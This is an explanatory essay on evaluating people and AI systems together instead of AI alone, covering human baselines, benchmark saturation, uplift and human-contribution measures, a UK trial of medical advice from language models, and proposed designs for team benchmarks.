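# Evaluating Human-AI Teams Instead of AI Alone, and Whether the Human Contribution Can Last

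## How AI is tested alone and how a team is scored

Human-AI team evaluation means scoring a person and an AI system on a task they do together. Most tests of AI leave the person out. Haupt and Brynjolfsson (2025), in *AI Should Not Be An Imitation Game*, argue that researchers should run more joint tests, which they call centaur evaluations. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, make a similar case and speak of "cyborg" systems. Both papers argue that the usual tests push developers towards AI that replaces people. The obvious worry is that as AI keeps improving, a person who helps today may only get in the way later.

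A solo evaluation tests an AI system on a task with no person involved. A team evaluation scores a person and an AI working together.

### Benchmarks and human baselines

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI should not be an imitation game* describes the usual format, in which a model gets an input, produces an output and earns a score, with no human collaborator. A score of 55% means little by itself, so researchers often give the same tasks to people, whose score is called the human baseline.

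Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* describes an early example. About five years ago, OpenAI gave an exam of basic maths problems to children between nine and twelve and to a model it had trained for the purpose. The children scored 60% and the model scored 55%, which elated the researchers. By 2023, the company's top model did the same exam easily.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, machine-learning researchers conventionally consider a problem solved when the best system *autonomously* passes a human baseline. By this standard, a system that gets 95% of answers right only when a person checks its work has not solved the problem.

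A human baseline depends on which people it represents. OpenAI's researchers also wrote that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem on that maths exam, so the baseline was 60% or near 100% depending on which children one had in mind. The word "superhuman" is similarly ambiguous. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) points out that it could mean better than the average person, the average expert, any human, or all of humanity together. Several researchers have therefore drawn up rules for reporting baselines. *BetterBench* (2024), a scheme for grading benchmarks, gives full marks on this point only if a benchmark's makers report the human score and explain how they got it, including whether the people were average or expert. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI developers, adds the number of participants, the resources they had, and any important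 differences between their test and the AI's.

Even a careful human baseline involves choices. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small, unfamiliar games that come without instructions. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the organisation tested about 500 members of the public and set each level's baseline at the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Excluding players who failed a level makes its baseline harder to beat than a median over everyone would be. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

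An AI that beats people on a test may not beat them at the job. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, reached human level on the bar exam, but *Evaluating AI Evaluation* warns against concluding that it could practise law. The exam predicts legal ability in people because those who do well on it tend to have other relevant skills too. Nobody has shown that the same skills go together in a model.

### Saturation

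A benchmark is saturated when the best systems score so high that it can no longer distinguish them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation by two conditions together: the differences among the top systems are within measurement error, and their scores are close to the highest the benchmark seems to allow. The paper uses the term stagnation when the top systems cluster at a low score. Reaching human level does not in itself mean saturation, since two systems can both beat people and still differ clearly from each other. Nearly half of the 60 language benchmarks in the study showed saturation.

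FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level maths problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, went through the whole process in 2026. In January, The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* gave the record as 31%, up from 19%. By June, on a revised version of the problems, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 88% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about 75%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. Then came OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the launch announcement for that model, with a score of 98%. In September the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI), in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), reported that Astra had cracked the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch had declared the tier saturated. A better system than Astra could now gain two points at most. (Thirteen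 points on a few dozen problems is only a handful of answers, so even the June ranking deserves some caution.)

AI still cannot resolve many open problems in mathematics. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom tested five AIs on 68 problems that mathematicians had not yet resolved. Astra scored 3% and the others scored zero.

Developers tend to stop reporting saturated tests. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) finds no published score for GPT-5.6 or Claude Opus 5 on MMLU, an older general-knowledge test, though it notes that a developer may omit a test because of cost or positioning. Saturation is a more basic problem for team evaluation, because if the AI alone scores 98 out of 100, no partner can add more than two points.

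### Three arms and three differences

Augmentation means using AI to increase what a person can do in a task they still take part in, while automation means using AI to do the task without them. A translator who revises AI drafts is using AI for augmentation, while an agency that sends the drafts straight to the client has automated the job. Both may use the same model, so the model's solo score is not enough to tell which use gives the better translation.

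To find out, a researcher has to compare three conditions, or arms. In one arm people work alone, and their average score is H. In another the AI works alone and scores A. In the last a person and the AI work as a team and score T. Three differences follow:

- uplift = T − H, how much better people do with the AI than without it;
- human contribution = T − A, how much better the team does than the AI alone;
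- synergy = T − max(H, A), whether the team beats its better member.

Terms vary between authors. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) uses "human augmentation" to mean that a team beats the person alone, which is called positive uplift here. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab uses "uplift" both for what the AI adds to the person and for what the person adds to the AI.

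Suppose people score 60 on a task. They work with an AI that would score 70 alone, and together they score 75. A year later, the same people work with a new AI that would score 90 alone, and together they score 85. The table shows these invented cases alongside two real ones that Vaccaro and colleagues discuss. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and in the other, they identified birds in photographs.

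| Case | H | A | T | Uplift | Human contribution | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented, older AI | 60 | 70 | 75 | +15 | +5 | +5 |
| Invented, newer AI | 60 | 90 | 85 | +25 | −5 | −5 |
| Fake hotel reviews | 55 | 73 | 69 | +14 | −4 | −4 |
| Bird photographs | 81 | 73 | 90 | +9 | +17 | +9 |

The newer AI succeeds on uplift, since people now gain 25 points from it, up from 15 with the older one. It fails on human contribution and synergy because the AI alone would have scored 90, more than the team scored. The measures also conflict in the real cases. The AI was right 73% of the time on both the hotel reviews and the birds. Uplift was larger for the hotel reviews, but the team scored four points lower than the AI alone. On the birds, the team scored higher than either the people or the AI alone.

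Uplift equals the human contribution plus (A − H), the AI's own lead over the person. As the AI improves, this lead grows, and uplift can grow with it even if the human contribution shrinks or becomes negative. A study with no AI-alone arm therefore can't show whether the person improved on the AI's score or lowered it. If people scored 60 alone and 85 with the AI, for example, the person added 15 points if the AI alone would have scored 70, but took away five if it would have scored 90.

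This gap is common. An uplift study is an experiment, usually randomized, that measures how access to an AI changes people's performance, so it mainly compares T with H. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many studies of human-AI systems focus on that comparison. They required all three scores, among other conditions, and kept 74 of the 5,126 papers their search found. They acknowledge that requiring all three scores excluded tasks that a person or an AI cannot do alone but can do with the other's help.

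Uplift, the team's gain over the unaided person, is still the right measure where law, ethics or safety rules out full automation, as Vaccaro and colleagues say. If a hospital must have a doctor make the diagnosis, it can't use the AI alone, which scores 90, so it has to choose between the doctor alone, who scores 60, and the doctor with AI, who scores 85.

Synergy is always the smaller of the other two differences. It equals the human contribution when the AI is the stronger member, but the two differ when the person is stronger. For example, suppose an expert would score 80 alone and an AI would score 60, but the AI's bad advice drags the team down to 70. The human contribution is +10 because the team outscored the AI, and the synergy is −10 because the expert would have done better by ignoring the AI.

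### What counts as working alone

All of this takes for granted that everybody agrees on what H, A and T are. Often they don't.

If a person pastes in whatever the AI answers, the team's score is the AI's score and the human contribution is zero, which seems right. But with the newer AI from the table, this person's uplift is +30, higher than the +25 of the people who stopped to think. Anyone who judged by uplift alone would conclude that copying is the best way to work with an AI. On that task it would be, but the study would be measuring automation instead of teamwork.

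The human contribution can also be zero when the person works hard. If a person corrects five of the AI's mistakes in every hundred answers but changes five right answers to wrong ones, T again equals A. To distinguish this person from the copyist, a researcher needs a record of overrides, the cases where the person replaced the AI's answer with another. Kulveit and colleagues propose recording how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions and how often they are right to do so.

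Even an AI tested alone depends on human work. *Cyborg evals* notes in a footnote that "AI only" is a fuzzy idea, because somebody has to write the prompt and build the harness, the software that passes the task to the model, supplies its tools and decides what it can carry over from one step to the next. This work can greatly affect the score. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize measured Astra's best score as 62.7% with a plain harness that is the same for every company's models, and as 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own features for managing the model's memory. If a team with Astra had scored 80%, the human contribution would be about +17 points by the first figure and about −20 by the second. It is also easy to compare scores from different harnesses by mistake. The news site TNW admitted in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had done this, setting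 Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

One workable rule is to credit the AI with preparation that stays the same for every task and the person with help on a particular task. By this rule, Adamczewski and Bloom's test measures AI alone, because the models work inside a fixed, published harness with a budget of $300 per problem and no human guidance. Adamczewski and Bloom object that when AI was earlier announced to have solved open problems, mathematicians may have steered the search to an unknown degree, so those were perhaps team results.

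The harness for A then depends on the purpose. To isolate what the person adds, the AI alone should have the same harness as the team's AI. A company deciding whether to keep the person in the job should test the AI alone with the best harness it can get.

The person-alone arm is also poorly defined. *Cyborg evals* argues that most software engineers now depend so heavily on AI that they would be much slower without it than engineers were before they had it. A study that takes the AI away from such people gets a low H, which inflates the uplift.

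Unequal time and computing power can also distort the comparison. Suppose the team has an hour and can question the model as often as it likes, while the AI alone gets one quick attempt. T − A then mixes what the person added with what the extra attempts added. The effect can be large. With the plain harness, Astra scored 17.5% on ARC-AGI-3 at the "low" reasoning effort setting and 62.7% at the maximum. A researcher who gave the team the maximum setting and tested the AI alone on the low one would credit people with about 45 points that came from the change in setting. Using the same setting and number of attempts for both removes that part of the problem. But the hour of human time has no exact AI equivalent, so the Stanford Digital Economy Lab wants the team's score reported with the minutes and computing budget used.

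The hardest case may be the user who brings the AI only tasks that suit it. The Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use the company's Claude models, tracks among other things the longest tasks that succeed in real sessions. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this figure implicitly measures a team, since the user picks suitable tasks, corrects the output, solves some parts and steers the rest.

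Suppose the AI alone would get 90% right on half of 100 tasks and 30% on the other half, for an A of 60. If a user brings it only the easy half, the success rate is 90%. The AI would have scored the same on those tasks alone, so comparing that 90 with 60 wrongly credits the human with +30. Now suppose the user has to finish all 100 tasks and does the hard half by hand, getting 70% right. The team scores 80, and the human contribution is a real +20, which comes entirely from knowing what to hand over. Whether choosing tasks counts as a contribution therefore depends on what happens to the tasks left behind, and a researcher can only know that by fixing the list of tasks beforehand and scoring every one in all three arms.

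## The case for testing people and AI together

Supporters of team evaluation give two main reasons for it. The steering argument is that if developers compete on tests that leave people out, they will build AI that leaves people out. The validity argument is that the score an AI gets alone is a poor guide to how well people do with it. Someone can accept one argument and reject the other. For example, a person who doesn't mind if AI replaces translators may still want to know which AI helps a translator most.

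### The steering argument

The argument makes four claims:

1. Benchmarks direct AI research.
2. Solo benchmarks reward AI that replaces people.
3. Team benchmarks would reward AI that complements people instead.
4. The gains from AI spread more widely when it complements people than when it replaces them.

If all four claims hold, anyone who wants the gains to spread widely has a reason to build team benchmarks. None is obviously false, but each needs some qualification, and the claim about what team benchmarks would reward needs a lot.

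### Who gains when AI helps people

The other claims matter because of the claim about who gains, which goes back to Brynjolfsson's *The Turing Trap* (2022), an essay he wrote three years before the centaur paper. He argues that workers have bargaining power when they know something their employer needs. They can demand higher pay and a say in decisions, and nobody can take the knowledge out of their heads and sell it. Once the same knowledge is in a machine, a company can own it outright and do without the workers. A fully automated society could still be very rich, and its government could share the proceeds with everyone. But people living on those payments would depend on whoever controlled the machines, and they would have little to bargain with if the payments shrank. Brynjolfsson calls this the Turing Trap, after Alan Turing, who proposed in 1950 to test a machine by whether its answers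 could pass for a human's.

Some historical evidence supports him. The median hourly wage has grown more than tenfold since 1820. An employer will pay more for someone with a bulldozer than for someone with a shovel. He also asks readers to imagine that 3,500 years ago the mythical inventor Daedalus had built machines that did every job in Greece, from herding sheep to repairing carts. The Greeks would have had endless leisure and free pots, but nothing like modern health or living standards, because most of the value people have created since then came from goods that did not yet exist.

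The thought experiment is a good argument that inventing new things is better than making old things cheaper. It is less clearly an argument for augmentation, since an AI working alone might invent new things too.

Augmentation is also hard to distinguish from automation. Suppose an AI translates contracts so well that nobody needs to check its translations. A translator loses a job to automation, but a small furniture maker who could never afford a translator can now sell abroad, so the same AI augments the furniture maker's work. A benchmark that paired people with the AI would show that translators add nothing to its output, but that furniture makers can do far more with it than without it.

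Brynjolfsson concedes much of this. He writes that most technologies both augment and replace workers, depending on how people deploy them, and he doubts that any government official could sort them into those two groups in advance. He therefore prefers broad incentives, such as taxing income from work no more heavily than income from capital. In 2021, the top US federal rates were 37% on income from work and 20% on long-term capital gains. There is no obvious reason a benchmark designer would sort technologies better than an official.

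Even if the claim is true of whole economies, a team score can't show whether a particular product will spread its gains widely. In his own example, jet engines let each pilot carry far more passengers per hour, and the number of pilots still grew because demand for air travel grew even faster. If demand had been flat, the same engines would have put pilots out of work, but a test of pilots with and without jets would have recorded the same improvement.

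### Whether benchmarks direct research

Haupt and Brynjolfsson assume that benchmarks direct research, and Kulveit and colleagues agree. Economists usually explain the direction of technology by prices and policy, but Kulveit and colleagues want to add smaller causes, such as what researchers can publish and which leaderboards they compete on. Copying people is also convenient because, according to Brynjolfsson, professors struggle to find student projects that are new, useful and achievable, and a task that people already do is at least possible. On the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's page for the centaur project, Haupt worries that "we self-inflict automation on our society unnecessarily."

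The main objection is that AI companies build whatever is most profitable. *The Turing Trap* itself supplies much of the evidence for this. Brynjolfsson describes three groups as drawn to automation: technologists, businesses, and the policy-makers who set taxes. Businesses are drawn to it because labour is the largest cost in almost every company's budget and many investors prefer firms that can grow without hiring. A new leaderboard would not change labour costs or taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues do not estimate how much benchmarks matter compared with these pressures.

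A defender of the argument can reply that benchmarks partly determine where the money goes. Haupt and Brynjolfsson point out that somebody choosing between ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini needs to know which is good at the task. Replacement is also easy to measure. As Brynjolfsson notes, a manager who gives a machine a task that a person already does can compare the results before and after. If there were an accepted measure of teamwork, a company could advertise its product's score on that instead.

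It is unclear how much customers care about scores, though. In *Evaluations at Work*, Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) argue that users decide what to ask an AI for based mostly on their own experience with it. They also suspect that benchmarks are losing importance as a common language between laboratories because systems saturate them so quickly.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that getting an AI to explain itself to a human colleague, or adapt to one, is a hard technical problem in its own right. They expect the objection that studying people at work isn't really AI research, and some researchers might refuse to be steered toward it on those grounds.

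Benchmarks probably have some influence on what researchers build, but nobody has shown that this influence is strong enough to outweigh demand from customers who want smaller payrolls.

### Whether solo benchmarks reward replacement

An employer who is thinking of replacing someone with an AI wants to know how well the AI works alone, but a solo score leaves out most of what makes a good colleague. Kulveit and colleagues mention asking clarifying questions, admitting uncertainty, adapting to what the other person knows and intends, and helping that person learn. Most benchmarks reward a confident, definite answer, so an AI that asked what an ambiguous question meant would usually get no marks, even though a client might appreciate being asked.

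Kulveit and colleagues describe Haupt and Brynjolfsson as seeking an economy in which human labour stays relevant. They themselves share that aim but also value cooperative skills in AI for their own sake. If human labour lost its economic value, the economic reason for team tests would disappear, but people would still be better off with an AI that asked them what they wanted. The papers differ less in practice, because Haupt and Brynjolfsson also want to measure how helpful an AI is and how well people can understand it.

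The objection to testing people and AI together is that an AI that is better at a task alone is usually also better at helping people with it. If the two abilities always went together, benchmarks that test AI alone would lead developers to build good assistants without aiming to.

*CentaurBench* (Wongchamcharoen, Gulati and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the AI that is best at doing a task is also best at helping with it, using seven real-world work tasks. In one condition, an AI did the task itself. In the other, it wrote advice for a weaker AI, the "worker", which then did the task. A panel of AI judges compared the results blind. The models' rankings in the two conditions were only modestly correlated, and on five of the seven tasks the best model at doing the work was not the best at helping with it. On three tasks the worker did better without advice than with advice from any model,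 and only one model's advice improved the worker's results on average.

This is decent evidence that doing a task and helping with one are different abilities. But the worker was an AI, and people may respond quite differently to advice. A person might ignore a bad suggestion that a weak model would follow exactly. The result supports the steering argument's claim that solo benchmarks neglect assistance, but it doesn't show how much worse off this neglect leaves people.

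### Whether team benchmarks would reward complementing people

This is the weakest part of the argument, because a team's score rises not only when the AI becomes a better partner but also when it becomes better at working alone. A developer competing for the highest team score would be pleased with the newer AI in the previous section's invented example, even though its human partners made the results worse.

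A translator might use either of two AIs. The first produces a finished translation with 95% of sentences right, leaving her nothing to do. The second gets fewer sentences right but marks those that may be wrong, and after she fixes them the text is also 95% right. A benchmark that records only the team's score would give both the same result, even though the first AI replaces the translator and the second complements her.

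In *The Turing Trap*, Brynjolfsson calls for benchmarks that favour systems able to "exceed anything that could be done by humans alone", but an AI that did all the work itself and outperformed people would meet that standard.

If AIs are ranked by the human contribution, T − A, instead of the team's score, a developer can raise an AI's rank by making the AI worse. Suppose an AI scores 70 alone and 75 with a person, and its developer modifies it to refuse to give a final answer unless a person confirms it. The AI now scores 0 alone and still scores 75 with a person, so the human contribution rises from 5 to 75 although the team does no better.

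*Cyborg evals* instead proposes choosing tasks that are easy for a person and an AI together but hard for the AI alone. A developer can't make much progress on such tasks while ignoring the person. This works until the AI learns to do the tasks alone, and then somebody has to find new ones.

Kulveit and colleagues would score things besides the quality of the work, including how much users learn and how much control they feel they have. An AI that did everything itself would lose marks because its users had learned nothing. That is a good answer to the objection, but it relies on the extra measures rather than the team's score, and someone has to decide how many points of accuracy a point of learning is worth.

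The aims of team testing can also conflict. Lepine and colleagues studied people who used an AI for a financial valuation. Using more of the AI's material generally improved the result, but the benefit was smaller when the AI's information was far from what the users already knew. They conclude that an AI that deliberately introduces new ideas into the conversation may harm the work. Yet Kulveit and colleagues hope team tests will encourage several abilities in AI, including stimulating curiosity. Given Lepine and colleagues' findings, a team benchmark that scored only the finished valuation might lead developers to avoid building that ability.

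Replacing solo benchmarks with team benchmarks would not be enough to steer AI towards complementing people. The result would also depend heavily on the tasks and on what else the designers chose to score.

### The validity argument

The validity argument does not depend on economics. Its premises are that much AI use involves a person, that scores for AI alone predict the results of such use poorly, and that team scores predict them better.

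The first of these claims is true, but it leaves out a lot of use. Kulveit and colleagues cite the Anthropic Economic Index, in which software classified 52% of the tasks people brought to Claude as augmentation, up from 47% in 2025, leaving nearly half outside that category. When somebody hands over a task completely, the AI's solo score may be the right measure. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and don't want to abolish solo tests. They say a self-driving car, for instance, absolutely needs them, even though it shares the road with other drivers and somebody may have to take the wheel.

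Solo scores are likely to mislead for several reasons. Lepine and colleagues observe that most benchmarks consist of a single question and a single answer, whereas people and AI adjust to each other over a long exchange. Developers sometimes raise a model's score by asking it the same question many times and taking a majority vote, which few users would do. Exams are imperfect even for people. The American medical school admissions test predicts later multiple-choice results, but not how well students do in their first year of clinical training.

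Lepine and colleagues go further and say that person and AI become so entangled that nobody can cleanly credit either with the result. But T − A still measures the human contribution, because calculating it requires only the two scores, not a record of who wrote which sentence.

### A trial of medical advice

The best evidence that solo scores mislead comes from medicine. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial with 1,298 adults in the UK, reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. Three doctors wrote ten everyday medical scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms. Participants had to imagine being the patient, choose an action and name any conditions they thought relevant.

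Bean and colleagues randomly assigned some participants to use one of three language models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or the health service's website. Each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models with no person involved.

| Model | Relevant condition named by the model alone | Relevant condition mentioned in a conversation with a user | Right action chosen by the model alone |
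|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, at least 56 percentage points below any of the models alone. The control group had significantly higher odds of naming one, by a factor of 1.76, so the uplift on this question was negative. People using the models chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time, which was not significantly different from the control group.

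The transcripts show that some of the models' knowledge never came up because users left out important symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's opening message gave only part of the necessary information. The models also made mistakes. When two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, a model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

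Users lost more information when they chose their final answers. The models' replies included a relevant condition in about two thirds of conversations, but users listed only about half of those conditions in their answers. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions users finally listed, 38.7% were correct, so they were hardly better than chance at picking out the right suggestions.

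The models' benchmark scores did not predict how poorly people would do when using them. Bean and colleagues tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, which is built from medical licensing exams, and the models usually passed. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right. The researchers also replaced the participants with AI models that played the patient. These simulated users got better results than real people, and their results poorly predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

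When the models in the trial worked alone, they had the whole scenario, neatly written up by doctors. No real patient comes with such a document, so the 95% describes a situation that hardly ever occurs. This weakens any claim that the patients "ruined" a good diagnosis, but it strengthens the validity argument, because the solo score measured performance in the wrong situation.

The models are also old. Participants used them between August and October 2024, and developers have since released far stronger ones. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but say it is unclear whether their users will too. A model that interviewed the patient as a doctor does might recover much of the missing information, but researchers would have to test it with patients to find out.

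Other users do much better. The trial in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* randomized 68 medical students to diagnose cases with or without a language model. Students with the model ranked the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without it. On one case, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, the figures were 85.3% and zero. The obvious explanation is that medical students know which symptoms to report and can recognise a sensible suggestion, although the studies also used different cases. A language model greatly helped one group and slightly hurt another group's performance, and a hospital couldn't have predicted which would happen from a licensing-exam score.

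Some evidence on the other side suggests that progress in AI alone does help people on average. *Scaling Laws for Economic Impacts* randomly assigned professionals models trained with different amounts of computing power. More computing power predictably makes a model better at its training objective, and the professionals finished their tasks faster with the better models. The analysis attributes about 56% of the time saved to computing power and the rest to better algorithms and users' own learning. This is compatible with the medical trial, because a general trend can hold across many models and tasks without helping someone choose one model for one group of patients.

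### The most accurate AI and the best teammate

In 2021, before today's chatbots, Bansal and colleagues asked in a paper title whether the most accurate AI was the best teammate. According to Kulveit and colleagues' summary of the paper, making an AI as accurate as possible can leave the team worse off, because people find it hard to predict when a very complex model will be wrong.

An invented example shows how this could happen. An older AI reads 100 forms and gets 80 right, misreading only the 20 handwritten ones. The clerk knows this, so she does those herself and gets 15 right, for a total of 95. A newer AI gets 90 right, but its ten mistakes follow no pattern, so the clerk doesn't know which forms to check. Checking them all would mean the AI saved her no work, so she accepts all its answers. The total is then 90, five fewer than before, even though the newer AI gets ten more forms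 right than the older one.

But predictable errors matter most when the available AIs are similarly accurate and all still fail fairly often. If the newer AI instead got 99 forms right, the clerk could accept everything and still beat her old total, even if she didn't understand its mistakes.

### How well a team score predicts use

A team test may still predict real use poorly, because the score depends on who is in the team. The two medical trials suggest that this effect can be very large. The participants in the British trial were healthy and earned £2.25 each, and frightened people might describe their symptoms better, or much worse, than they did.

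Lepine and colleagues describe a trade-off between studying people's use of AI in a laboratory and in a company. In a laboratory, researchers can watch how people use the AI, but the work only loosely resembles a real job. In a company, the job is real, but researchers often see only the finished product and have to guess how people made it. Results from one company also may not apply to another, because organisations with different rules and habits can do nominally the same task quite differently.

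A team test therefore needs its own check against real use. But unlike a test of the AI alone, it includes the step in which a person decides what to ask and what to believe. In the British trial, that step accounted for most of the failure.

### Tests of misuse

AI developers already accept a version of the validity argument when they worry about misuse. Kulveit and colleagues point out that testing whether an AI helps somebody design a biological weapon or spread misinformation means testing a person and an AI together, although in this case the testers hope the team will fail. They say testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the danger.

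What the person contributes can explain both this result and the apparently opposite medical one, where the AI's solo scores greatly overestimated what people could do. A would-be poisoner has hands, a plan and perhaps a laboratory, all of which a chatbot lacks. A patient contributes the symptoms, which the written scenario had already given the AI, and then has to choose among diagnoses without any training. A developer that tested only the AI could therefore underestimate the danger from the poisoner and overestimate the benefit to the patient.

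## How team evaluations are designed

Besides choosing tasks and a scoring rule, a researcher designing a team evaluation has to decide who will work with the AI, what that person and the AI can each see and do, and how long they have. Any of these decisions can change the score, so a team score means little without a description of them.

### The parts of a design

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab divides a team evaluation into the person, the interface and the scoring, with transcripts as an optional extra.

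Researchers can recruit the person from a pool of paid online workers or let each competitor bring their own. A company that brings its own person would presumably send someone who has practised with its model for months, so the score would measure what the model can do with a skilled user. A paid online worker is closer to an ordinary user. Researchers also have to decide how much training to allow. Kulveit and colleagues consider people's skill at working with AI a particularly important confounding variable, and suggest the field start by learning to measure it. Two programmers who write equally good code alone may get very different amounts of help from the same model.

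The interface determines how a person and a model can work together. Kulveit and colleagues describe a study of creative work by Chen and Chan (2024) that compared two ways of using a language model. When the model commented on people's drafts, non-experts produced work closer to the experts' standard. When the model wrote most of the text, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to what it had written. A team evaluation that tested only one of these uses would misrepresent how useful such models are to writers.

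An evaluation can score only the quality of the result, or also the time and computing power used. Transcripts help explain the score, as the conversations did in the British medical trial.

Team evaluations can use existing benchmarks or new tasks. Opening an existing benchmark to people takes little work, and the AI's solo score is often already available. But if the benchmark is saturated, a person can add almost nothing. New tasks can be closer to real work, but someone has to write and check them.

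Stanford researchers suggest running such tests on crowd-work sites, in competitions with a leaderboard for teams, and in products already in use. In a product, a company can randomly assign each user one of two models and compare how well the users do. This tests teams on real work, but it doesn't measure how the AI performs alone unless the company adds an AI-alone arm. The lab is still preparing its own centaur evaluations, according to its project page.

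### The production function

In economics, a production function gives the output a firm gets from each combination of capital and labour. Haupt and Brynjolfsson apply the idea to teams of people and AI. The Stanford lab writes it as

Y = f(K, L)

where Y is the team's score, K is the computing budget and L is the minutes of human time. The lab measures K in tokens, the small chunks of text that a language model reads and writes. Each model has its own function f, since the same person may do better with one model than with another.

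The table shows an invented function for one model and one kind of task. The numbers are scores out of 100.

| Human time (L) | No AI (K = 0) | 100,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | 0 | 50 | 65 |
| 10 minutes | 10 | 62 | 74 |
| 30 minutes | 35 | 74 | 79 |
| 60 minutes | 60 | 80 | 82 |

The top row gives the AI's score alone, f(K, 0), and the "No AI" column gives the person's, f(0, L). All the other cells are team scores. With an hour and a million tokens, the person alone scores 60 (H), the AI alone scores 65 (A) and the team scores 82 (T), so the uplift is 22 points and the human contribution is 17. With an hour and only 100,000 tokens, A is 50 and T is 80, so the human contribution is 30. The same person works for an hour in both cases, but she contributes more in the second because the AI achieves less alone with fewer tokens.

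The value of one more minute of human time, ∂f/∂L, is the slope down a column of the table. With 100,000 tokens, the first ten minutes add 12 points, or 1.2 points a minute, and the last thirty add six, or 0.2 points a minute. With a million tokens, these rates fall to 0.9 and 0.1. An employer could reasonably conclude that a quick check by a person is well worth paying for but a full hour is not.

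The table also shows how far computing power can substitute for human time. Thirty minutes with 100,000 tokens and ten minutes with a million tokens both give a score of 74, so in this case 900,000 extra tokens replace 20 minutes of work. If a million tokens cost $10 and an hour of the person's time costs $60, the extra tokens cost $9 and the 20 minutes they replace cost $20, so it is cheaper to reach 74 with less human time.

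The ranking of models can also depend on L. Suppose another model scores 60 alone with 100,000 tokens but only 70 when a person spends half an hour with it. It beats the model in the table 60 to 50 when both work alone, but loses 70 to 74 when both have that half hour of help. A leaderboard that fixes L at zero would rank it higher, which is the wrong order for people who intend to spend half an hour on the task.

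According to Kulveit and colleagues, Haupt and Brynjolfsson suggest estimating f with randomized trials. A researcher would assign some people ten minutes and others thirty, then compare the results. If people chose their own times, they would spend longer on hard tasks, which could make it look as if extra minutes lower the score.

The function counts every minute of human time equally, though it matters whether the person is an expert or a beginner and when they step in. For example, a minute spent telling the AI that it has misunderstood the job may save the whole project early on but be nearly worthless an hour later.

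### What else to measure

Kulveit and colleagues propose 13 measures in three groups:

| Group | Measures |
|---|---|
| Team task performance | quality of the outcome, efficiency, robustness, innovation |
| Outcomes for the person | satisfaction, improvement in skill, mental effort, appropriate trust in the AI, sense of control |
| Fluency of collaboration | efficiency of communication, shared understanding, the AI's adaptability, recovery from mistakes |

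Since no study could give all 13 equal weight, Kulveit and colleagues would choose among them by the kind of work. When a person and an AI write code together in real time, the researcher should look at how smoothly they take turns. When an AI drafts a document for someone to edit later, the researcher should look at how much better the final version is and how easy the draft was to revise. When an AI recommends and a person decides, the researcher should look at whether the person overrides the right recommendations. When an AI decides and a person only supervises, the main measures are how many errors the person catches and whether the person stays attentive.

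If researchers use this flexibility to each pick different measures and weights, the same AI could rank first on one team benchmark and last on another without either benchmark being wrong. A developer could then advertise only the most favorable result.

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, Kulveit and colleagues propose evaluating systems in three tiers. Every new system would take ordinary solo tests, which are fast and cheap. Developers would then use simulated users to try out changes to how the system collaborates. Tests with real people would be only for systems close to release, or for setting a baseline in a field where nobody has measured teams before.

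The solo tests could screen out the wrong systems, though. In the earlier example of the clerk and the handwritten forms, the less accurate AI made the better teammate. If developers kept only the top solo scorers, they would never test that AI with a person. It would be safer to use the solo tests to reject systems that can't do the job at all and to ignore small differences among the rest.

Kulveit and colleagues also sketch a first study. Its tasks would be real issues from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs or request features. Participants would work in one of four conditions:

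- a person alone;
- an AI alone;
- a person and an AI working at the same time;
- a person and an AI working asynchronously, for example with the AI writing a fix that the person reviews later.

The researchers would count the issues resolved, time the work, record overrides, and judge the code by how much of it the tests cover and whether reviewers accept it. Participants would also solve a separate set of problems without AI before and after the session, to show whether they had learned anything from working with it.

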